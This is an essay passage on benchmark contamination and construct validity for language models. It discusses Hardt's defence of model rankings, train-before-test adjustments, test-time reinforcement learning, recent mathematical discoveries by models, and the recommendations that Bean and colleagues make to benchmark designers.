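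Their other reply is that a model could interpolate, or fill in the gaps between known examples, so well that users do not notice. It is unclear how close this would come to real out-of-distribution generalisation. Suppose a model gets 90% of familiar requests right and 30% of unfamiliar ones. In an office where 95% of requests are familiar, its accuracy is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 30%, or 87%. In a research group where half are unfamiliar, it is 60%. The model would score 90% on a benchmark of familiar items, and neither group could tell from that score which answers to distrust.

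The objection also does not excuse leaked items. Practice on thousands of bug fixes may help a model repair a new bug, but memorising the fixes in SWE-bench Verified raises the benchmark score and does little to help a company whose code has different bugs.

### Benchmarks only need to rank models

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks on other grounds. In his article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems announcing his book on benchmarks, he grants that researchers overfit to them and exploit flaws in the data, but points out that competition on them drove much of the progress in machine learning. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes his description of benchmarks as "the mistake that made machine learning".

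Hardt's explanation is that model rankings tend to carry over to new data even when accuracies do not. This happened with the new ImageNet test images that Recht and colleagues collected in 2019. Hardt adds that rankings on CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in only ten classes, largely agree with those on ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) went further with ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch and got the same ranking as on ImageNet.

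When a benchmark is used to choose between models, exposure to its material doesn't matter if it adds the same number of points to every score, because the best model still comes first. The order can change only when the additions differ. If one model would score 70% without exposure and another 66%, and exposure adds 3 points to the first and 9 to the second, the weaker model will lead by 75% to 73%.

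A ranking also cannot show whether the best model is good enough for a job. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* describes a policy researcher who says that an MMLU score certifies almost nothing about fitness for a real setting, and a machine learning researcher who answers that benchmarks have guided a decade of progress. Koyejo thinks both are right, because they are talking about different uses of the score. A hospital needs evidence that a model is fit for its setting, so Hardt's defence would not help it much.

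The conditions that kept rankings stable are also weaker for language models. Every network in the ImageNot experiment learned from the same images, but each language model developer uses a different corpus. Hardt warns that a worse model may score higher simply because it "crammed better for the test".

Combining many tasks into one ranking creates a separate problem, which Hardt compares to voting. Suppose a leaderboard averages ranks across three tasks, and model A wins overall because it beats model B on the first two and loses only on the third. Then someone adds two weaker models that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's ranks are now 1, 1 and 4, and B's are 2, 2 and 1, so B wins although neither A nor B has changed.

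### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would give every model the same task training before comparing them, rather than try to ban training on the test task. This adjustment erased newer models' lead on MMLU and GSM8K. They explain their choice by comparison with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became common among athletes.

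The adjustment also changed a comparison between model families. Qwen 1.5, whose developers put instruction data into its pretraining mixture, initially beat Llama 2 and Pythia at equal computation on both benchmarks, and Pythia did no better than chance. After all three families received the same task training, their scores followed nearly the same trend, with none clearly superior. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much models released after November 2023 had improved the best accuracy available for a given amount of computation. The adjustment shrank that improvement by a factor of five to six.

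Changing the format of the MMLU questions had a similar effect. When the researchers removed the list of options and compared the probabilities the models gave to each possible answer, the newer models' lead fell to less than 1 point and was no longer significant. The newer models were better at multiple-choice questions but didn't necessarily know more.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested the adjustment on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model on a benchmark's training set before testing it, and measured how well the rankings from different benchmarks agreed by Kendall's τ:

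τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

The average Kendall's τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after the adjustment. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so two benchmarks agreed on an average of about 76% of pairs before the adjustment and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

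Leaked test items are unlikely to explain this agreement. The researchers also ranked models by how well they predicted text written in 2025, after the release of every model in the study. When they ranked base models this way before any fine-tuning, the ranking agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning at an average τ of 0.78. A model could not have memorised the 2025 text, so the rankings must partly reflect something more general.

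Fine-tuning every model on examples from the same source as the test makes the comparison fairer, but it brings back the practice that Linzen criticised. All the models can learn the same spurious correlations from those examples, so their scores still do not show that they have the intended ability. Fine-tuning also does not ensure that a model forgets test items it had already memorised.

The method is also hard to apply to the strongest models. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, and some commercial providers do not easily allow fine-tuning. Many newer benchmarks also have no training set to fine-tune on, and other data can be a poor substitute. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on 500 MATH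 problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one question with a known answer:

1. Train the model by reinforcement learning on that question, so that it learns the format.
2. Have it answer each benchmark question several times and reward the answers that match its most common one. This step does not use the answer key.

In the original papers, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra training in mathematical reasoning beat the base model by an average of 27 points. That gap nearly disappeared once all the models had gone through the two steps, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept an advantage. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task.

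Alternatively, the two steps may have taught the base model something that the other versions had already learned. Equal performance afterward does not show that the models were equally capable beforehand. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing a model's current performance, which matters to someone who plans to use it as it is, from its potential after training, which matters to someone who plans to adapt it.

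The training might also suit the model to a single benchmark. To check for this, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the MATH problems and found almost the same accuracy on the other half. This is good evidence that the models did not just fit the particular questions, but they could still have learned patterns that both halves share. Spiesberger and colleagues used murder mysteries to show how large the gain from such patterns can be.

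A lack of practice can also make a score too low. Before task training, the older models in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study began to beat chance on MMLU at roughly the amount of training computation used for Pythia 6.9B. After practice on 64,000 examples, they needed only about as much as Pythia 410M. Wang and Heckel found that base models did poorly on MIMIC-CDM, a clinical diagnosis benchmark, but were about as accurate as doctors after the two-step training. A low score on an unfamiliar format is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, or at least that it could not acquire it quickly.

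### Models have solved open problems

Recent results in mathematics refute the broader claim, made by some sceptics, that exposure explains model success in general. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946 and which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another, is false in three or more dimensions.

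No training text could have contained either answer, because nobody had found it yet. Exhaustive search is also an unlikely explanation for the Jacobian result. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to check but very unlikely to be found by brute force. The models may well have combined methods from their training, as mathematicians combine methods they have read about, but that still counts as success on an unfamiliar problem.

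These results make it less plausible that a strong model's high score in mathematics is all recall, but they do not show how many points of a particular score came from exposure. A discovery shows that a system solved a problem at least once, with whatever computing time, attempts and human help it had, while a benchmark score is a success rate on a fixed set of questions under other conditions, and often for another model. A model that can solve new problems may also have memorized old ones. GPT-5.2 could write working code, yet it also had information about SWE-bench Verified fixes that the task descriptions did not give.

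The evidence is also specific to mathematics. A new proof is weak evidence that the same model can diagnose an unusual illness, because a high score on diagnosis might still come from published case reports in its training data.

### What it would take to justify the inference

Whether exposure can raise a score without the ability depends on which ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Nwadike and colleagues cite an MMLU question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, which is "appeal to ignorance". Nobody could work out that name by reasoning alone, so a model that remembers the definition has shown the relevant knowledge. However, its answer is poor evidence of reasoning. To test reasoning, Nwadike and colleagues would check whether the intermediate steps are valid and whether they reflect how the model reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues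 acknowledged that the second is hard to establish from written reasoning.

Deciding what a score supports is a question of construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they measured | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence for their own construct validity | 53.4% |
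| Reused data from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Compared results with those of similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were of contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". Few benchmarks used complete tasks from real work, which also weakens the defence that most real use involves familiar material. A score on familiar items shows how well a model will serve its users only if the items resemble what users ask for.

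The percentages are approximate. One expert usually judged each paper, and agreement was moderate on the 46 papers that two people reviewed (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review covered papers through 2024 and left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark designers:

1. Define the ability precisely and measure its parts separately.
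2. Keep other skills, such as following a strict output format, from affecting the score.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task. Questions from an exam without calculators, for example, have convenient numbers and do not show how a model handles awkward ones.
4. Explain the limits of any reused dataset.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Report sample sizes and uncertainty, and use statistical methods to compare models.
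7. Study the errors to see whether they come from a lack of the intended ability.
8. Justify the choice of tasks and metrics, and compare the benchmark with others.

Benchmark designers should build in tests that detect contamination, keep some items private, and check whether common training corpora contain the source material. Given Spiesberger and colleagues' results, some of the private items should come from a different source than the public ones.

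*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that different tests of mathematical reasoning should give similar results if they measure the same thing (convergent validity). The pattern of correlations between benchmarks should also distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity).

Zhang and colleagues' rankings gave better evidence that benchmarks of the same ability agree than that benchmarks of different abilities diverge. After the models received equal training, agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from a τ of 0.55 to 0.84. But the two medical benchmarks agreed with the question-answering benchmarks (0.81) about as well as with each other (0.80). A single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, and it rose with pretraining computation. The medical benchmarks may therefore measure a model's general strength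 more than any separate medical ability. Agreement between unadjusted scores can also mislead, since a developer who trains on material like several benchmarks can raise all of their scores together.

Bean and colleagues applied their recommendations to GSM8K as an example. They judged it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, though contamination had probably contributed to rising scores. They would add held-out items and a canary string, a distinctive marker that helps developers find and remove copies of the test. They also asked for more clarity when people use the scores as evidence of logical reasoning, because the problems also test reading comprehension and arithmetic.
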